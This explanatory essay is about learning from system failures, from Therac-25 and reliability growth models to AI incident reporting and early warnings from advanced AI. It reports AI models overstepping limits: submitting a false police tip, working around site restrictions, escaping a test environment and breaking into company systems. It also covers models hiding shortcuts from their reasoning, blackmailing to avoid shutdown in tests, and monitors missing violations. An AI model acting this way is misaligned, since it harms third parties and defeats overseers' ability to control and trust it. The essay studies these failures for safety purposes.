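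Waymo chose to repair its system when it could have restricted its use. After its cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, the school district asked it to keep them off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused and relied on a software update, which it registered as a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. The federal regulator is now investigating that repair. Waymo could argue that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, and that passengers would have taken other cars instead. That is a much stronger reason not to withdraw the whole fleet than not to pause for a few hours on school days while the company tested the repair.

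### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model, told Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It was doing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a form for tips. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect.

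This was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Other models had exploited a flaw to run commands on a university's server, submitted a real government form, and reached data normally available only for a fee. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping.

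The false tip had a simpler cause, which was a gap in the model's instructions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms in general. This approach works only if someone can list every harmful action in advance, which is hard when the model may visit any page on the internet. A safer rule would have let the model read pages but blocked it from sending anything to a site that a person had not approved.

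Anthropic said that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. That seems a fair description of what happened, but it was the police website's spam filter that stopped the tip. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, so notifying the police faster would have made little difference on its own.

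Anthropic did limit further harm. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that the company cut off live internet access for internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards were reliable, and that it was changing training exercises that rewarded models for getting around restrictions. In Anthropic's tests, new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases. Those tests show little about whether the tools would stop a new workaround, because Anthropic already knew what the reported cases looked like. Showing that unauthorised actions had become rare would take thousands of realistic browsing sessions without one.

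Anthropic had already learned that a search can miss cases. In July 2026 it began reviewing tests in which models might have broken into real computer systems, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

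The search was thorough by ordinary standards, but finding all four known incidents does not prove that it would find nearly all the unknown ones. A search that detects only 47 per cent of incidents would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding all four (0.47<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.05). The reviewer was also a model from the same family, so it might overlook behaviour that it would itself treat as normal.

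### Who must report, and how soon

When the Therac-25 accidents began, American law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. In 1989, government auditors found that the FDA knew of fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Congress extended the reporting requirement to hospitals in 1990.

Lawmakers have now begun to set deadlines for AI companies.

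| Law | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for developers of the most advanced models | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, for large developers of such models | 72 hours | None | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for providers of high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, from December 2027 for most systems |

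Since August 2025, the EU has also required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

These laws would not have required Anthropic to report the false tip. California's list of "critical safety incidents" mainly covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. New York's list is similar. The EU's definition is wider and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it might cover a system that led to wrongful prosecutions.

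The deadlines also begin only when a company learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one. Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering the tip, which would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one. Neither deadline would have applied to the 72 days before the discovery. An institution that uses an AI agent can shorten the delay in discovering an incident by requiring the supplier to log everything the agent sends to outsiders, and by checking a sample every week.

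### Should every surprise stop the system?

One argument for stopping is that an unexpected failure shows the list of known dangers was incomplete. Earlier tests may have measured the failures on that list very well, but they reveal little about one nobody thought to look for. Stopping after the first or second failure would also have saved lives in all three older cases.

Those who oppose stopping work after every surprise point out that complex systems surprise people constantly. *Unsafe at any AUC* treats failure as normal and advises organisations to rehearse for it. If every surprise stopped work, staff would have a strong reason not to report surprises. Stopping can also do harm, for example by making cancer patients wait for radiotherapy.

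The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows how this disagreement can play out. One therapist reported about 40 dose-rate errors on some days, and operators usually pressed a key and carried on. In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make the machine abandon the treatment after any such error. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could continue from five to three. The regulator's rule might have made the machine nearly unusable, but it would also have forced AECL to find out why the errors were so frequent. People who get used to continuing after warnings may miss a serious one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes a similar process, in which a good safety record makes people complacent and everyday practice slowly departs from the written procedures.

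Internet companies use a compromise called an error budget. If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the engineers stop releasing new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can override the rule, but must justify doing so in a formal review. This works for outages, where a company can decide how much failure it will accept, but not for fatal overdoses, because nobody should set an acceptable number of deaths.

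How much of a system's use to suspend should therefore depend on the harm the same cause could do next time. A strange but harmless answer from a chatbot only needs to be recorded and followed up. If the next failure could kill or imprison someone, and nobody knows the cause, the institution should stop relying on the system for that decision until the cause is found. This is often a smaller step than switching the system off. The Post Office could have kept using Horizon to sell stamps and pay out pensions, but stopped prosecuting people based on its figures.

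## How much do early failures tell us about later ones?

Repairing a fault usually makes a system more reliable. An airline or hospital with a long record of repairs may therefore want to predict how rare failures will become, and to know whether past failures resemble the ones it fears most.

### Extrapolating from repairs

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and repair its faults. A reliability growth model is a formula that engineers fit to the record of past repairs to predict the failure rate after the next one. It is attractive because it uses data from all of the debugging, not just from the period since the last repair.

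Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment on six programs. One of them improved quickly as its programmers removed bugs:

| Bugs removed | Failure probability per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.0008 |

They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures:

ln *p* = 0.2358 − 1.415*n*

Here *p* is the failure probability per input and *n* is the number of bugs. According to this formula, removing a bug multiplies the failure probability by e<sup>−1.415</sup>, or about 0.24, which eliminates roughly three-quarters of the remaining failures.

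A flight computer that takes ten inputs a second will process 360,000 inputs on a ten-hour flight. To keep the risk of failure on that flight to one in a billion, its chance of failing on any one input can be no more than about 2.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. By the formula, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level. The 23rd would cause one failure in about 107 trillion inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, they would have to remove between 9 and 58 bugs, and finding the last one would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

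The model saves little time because the last bug that must be removed causes failures almost as rarely as the standard allows. A system that already met the standard would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing once, only about three times as long as the testing that the model requires.

Even these figures are probably optimistic. The program's last three repairs together reduced the failure rate by a factor of 3.4, whereas the formula predicts a factor of about 70 for three repairs. If later repairs helped as little as these did, the programmers would have to remove about 65 more bugs instead of 17.

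Growth models work better for modest reliability targets. Littlewood thinks they can often predict failure rates at that level accurately, and engineers can find out which model to trust by comparing each one's earlier predictions with what happened. But reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 1,054 seconds after 130. The second estimate is less than four times the first, but testers had to run the system for almost 12 times as long to reach it.

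### Faults that almost never appear

The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and removing any one of them prevents fewer failures.

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published estimates of how often individual faults in nine of the company's software products would cause a failure. In every product, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Another 27 to 29 per cent would each cause one about once in 1,600 years. No more than about 1 per cent would each cause a failure as often as about once in 19 months.

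Suppose a program contains 1,000 faults of the rarest kind. Together they cause a failure every five years, but removing one of them lowers the failure rate by only 0.1 per cent. The programmers could investigate every failure for decades and correctly repair the fault behind each one, and the program would still fail nearly as often as before.

A supplier with many customers can find rare faults sooner. If 5,000 customers run the same program, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of use will appear somewhere about once a year. This helps only if customers report failures and somebody compares the reports, which did not happen soon enough with the Therac-25. The same fault also puts all 5,000 customers at risk.

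Adams studied conventional programs, in which an engineer can often correct a few lines without changing the rest. Developers usually repair a neural network by training it further, which changes many of its parameters at once. They may then find it hard to tell whether they have removed the cause of a failure or only its symptom.

### Did the repair remove the cause?

Google gave an example of the second outcome in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

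- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was disappearing. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The reasoning was still useful, since even at the end of the penalized run the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts.

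Training a model on cases that resemble a test can have a similar effect. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to stop Claude models from blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaging a competitor's work, in fictional test dilemmas. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

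But training directly on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on them, almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of fix risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

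They had more success training on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. This worked as well on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much training data, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a related result from a team led by Chloe Li, which trained models on documents explaining the values behind the desired behaviour before showing them examples of it. In situations not included in its training, one model's rate of misbehaviour when facing shutdown fell from 54 to 7 per cent. The team studied only this kind of misbehaviour, and did not test whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

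Some repairs do carry over to other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations with an auditor, and on larger models. This is encouraging, but all ten problems already had public tests, and researchers can't check a repair this way for a problem that nobody has described.

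It is also hard to tell from a single failure how widely its cause will affect a system's behavior. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments that had opposite results. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on many other graded tasks but otherwise behaved normally. It refused harmful requests, such as helping with a terrorist plot, unless the researchers told it that it was being graded and made the grader easy to see.

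An investigator should test a repair in situations that share the suspected cause but look different from the original failure. Finding the cause may become easier. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so developers can change those pressures and not just the behaviour they produce.

### When an update makes the record out of date

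Developers also retrain systems that have not failed. When a hospital's patients change or it buys new record software, a model trained on older data becomes less accurate. Retraining can restore its accuracy, but the hospital's long record of the model's performance then describes a version it no longer uses.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes *update opacity*, a problem that occurs when even experts cannot say why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Suppose a doctor enters the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor cannot tell whether the second diagnosis corrects an old mistake or introduces a new one. Small changes to the training data can cause such differences, and so can changing the order of the data.

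An update can raise an AI system's average score and still introduce new errors. Gagan Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring these with a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 930. If the compatibility score is 95 per cent, the update has corrected 75 errors but introduced 45 new ones. Doctors may have learned from experience not to check those 45 cases, because the old version got them right. Bansal's group found that people and AI together performed much worse just after updates, then recovered as people learned how the new version behaved.

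Hatherley considers several remedies and finds drawbacks in each. Software could try to explain why two versions disagree, but the explanation may not match what either version did. Developers could publish an "update card" listing the main changes, but it would rarely help a doctor with a particular patient. A high compatibility score means fewer surprises, but the score counts a trivial new error the same as a fatal one.

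The score is still the most practical of these for a buyer, who can calculate it by running both versions on past cases. The buyer should also look for a pattern in the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. These checks make the old record partly useful again, provided the developer did not train the new version on the same cases. They do not help with kinds of case that the record never included, so Littlewood's advice to restart the count after every change is still safer where an error could kill someone.

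If each hospital retrains its copy of a model on its own patients, the copies also gradually become different models, even though they share a name.

### Will advanced AI fail in small ways first?

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether its early failures will give enough warning of the worst ones. Some expect a series of smaller failures that developers and governments can learn from. Others expect certain failures to stay hidden until nobody can undo them.

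We might expect warnings because a system can usually do something badly before it can do it well. A model that tries to break into a computer or deceive its developers will probably be clumsy at first, and people will catch it.

In 2026, AI companies responded within months to failures that seem to have done limited harm. The Tribune's *TechTonic* reports that in July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. Other companies searched their own records and found more cases. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's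 most advanced model yet* reports that six companies then pledged to introduce stronger controls and monitoring. The pledge doesn't show that the companies have fixed the problems.

*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that warnings of human extinction are sincere but wrong. It sees AI as worsening existing dangers, such as pandemics and cyberattacks, and recommends preparing better for those. If that is right, many of AI's failures will be kinds that people already know how to study.

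The opposing case starts from how capable these systems may become. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that superhuman systems are very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that building them would be lethal. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. If a system with the wrong goals could predict when people would correct it, it might behave well until they were no longer able to. Its record until then would look exactly like a safe system's.

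There may also be little time between the first small failures and the first irreversible one. Bensinger and colleagues point out that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in about a year. Go is a special case, though, because a program can play millions of games against itself, and its losses are clear immediately and harm nobody. Progress could be slower in activities where mistakes cause serious damage or take years to discover.

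The incidents that seem to show the value of warnings are also the better evidence for hidden failures. According to the Tribune, the affected organisations had not noticed the first three break-ins that Anthropic found. Google disclosed in September that Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May. In both cases, the failures came to light late, and someone other than the victims found them.

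Detecting such failures may also become harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Based on these imperfect measures, the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British government test in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions. The checker missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. This was a single simulation, and OpenAI did not say how many records the test included or why the checker did worse with the reasoning.

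This shows that people can overlook serious failures even when the system is not especially good at hiding them, but it doesn't show that any model has been waiting for a chance to do something irreversible.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a dangerous system is to fail in a small way before it fails seriously. A clean record is reassuring only if most dangerous systems would have failed visibly by now. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what share would have done so among systems more capable than any that exist.

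Warnings are also useless if people ignore them. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* gives pandemics as an example. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and governments did not carry out most of them. Even after Covid-19, they provided only a fraction of the money needed. The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to expect more small failures from AI, but they don't justify assuming that a small failure will precede every large one, or that people will act on it in time.

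### When is learning from failure a sound policy?

An institution that plans to learn from failures accepts the harm they do until somebody finds and removes the cause. It can estimate that harm. Suppose a fault causes failures that each do harm *h*. People notice any one failure with probability *d*, and when they do, their repair removes the cause with probability *r*. Each failure then has a chance *dr* of leading to a successful repair, so on average there will be 1/(*dr*) failures before the fault is gone. The expected harm is

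*h* / (*dr*)

If the fault causes λ failures a year, removing it will take 1/(λ*dr*) years on average.

A bank is well placed to learn from card payments it wrongly blocks. If customers report nine in ten of these errors and half of the repairs work, the bank can expect to wrongly block about two payments before it removes the fault. Suppose instead that a fault in a sepsis alert causes deaths, staff link only one in ten of them to the alert, and half of the repairs work. The hospital can expect 20 deaths before it removes the fault. If the fault caused only one death every ten years, the hospital could expect to take 200 years to remove it.

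Learning from failure is therefore a sound policy when failures are visible, frequent enough to study, limited in harm, and similar in cause to the failures people fear most. The formula does not capture the last condition. Suppose 60 per cent of the risk of a catastrophe comes from faults that also cause small failures. Even if the institution repaired all those faults, the other 40 per cent of the risk would remain.

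A repair that hides the sign of a fault without fixing it makes matters worse because it lowers *d*, as the penalty did in Google's training run.

An institution can sometimes make up for a missing condition:

| What is missing | What the institution can do |
|---|---|
| Failures are hard to see | Check a random sample of outputs, including ones that nobody complained about |
| Failures are rare | Collect reports from every user, and try to provoke failures in tests |
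| One failure could do great harm | Add a simple backup that blocks the worst outcome |
| The feared failure may have a different cause | Look for other evidence, and do not count the record of small failures as reassurance |

Littlewood shows how much a simple backup can add to reliability. The Sizewell B reactor has a main shutdown system with 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Suppose a main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 per cent chance that its backup contains any design fault. Even if a faulty backup failed whenever the main system did, the chance of both failing would be one in a million per demand (0.0001 × 0.01). This assumes that a fault in the backup is no more likely when the main system is unreliable. Engineers could never demonstrate a one-in-a-million failure rate directly through testing, but they may be able to support each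 of the two less demanding claims.

### How oversight should change as the record grows

Suppose an insurer uses a model to copy figures from claim forms, where a clerk can find any error by looking at the form. The clerks might start by checking every output. After 3,000 correct outputs in a row, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. If the insurer can tolerate that rate, the clerks could check only one form in ten.

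The clerks should not stop checking altogether, because the record would stop growing and a new fault could go unnoticed. Suppose the model makes ten errors in its next 10,000 outputs. Clerks who check a random tenth of the outputs and recognise every error in that sample have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only 44 per cent of errors, as experts did when checking ratings of teaching videos, the chance falls to about 36 per cent. The insurer can estimate the share of errors its clerks recognise by planting a few and counting how many they catch.

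After one minor error of a familiar kind, the clerks could keep relying on the model but check somewhat more forms until the record improves. A single error in 3,000 outputs raises the upper limit on the model's error rate from about one in 1,000 to one in 640. If an error is of a new kind or could do serious harm, the insurer has reason to go back to checking every similar case until it understands the cause.

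Oversight should also tighten when an institution gives a system new powers, even if it has made no errors. Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail problem largely to such a change. Anthropic had trained the Claude 4 models to behave well mostly through ordinary conversations. That had been enough while people mainly used its models for chat, but not once the models could use tools and act on their own. A company that has relied on a chatbot for a year therefore knows little about how the same model will behave with access to the company's email and bank account.

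The record should come from real use wherever possible, since models can recognise tests. OpenAI measured how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. According to Exame, they did so in 57 to 84 per cent of attempts at one test, but in only 5 to 24 per cent of the real coding sessions OpenAI examined.

When one failure could be catastrophic, a growing track record can justify fewer routine checks but not removing the backup. The backup is there to stop a failure the institution hopes never to see, so years without such a failure are weak evidence that it cannot happen.
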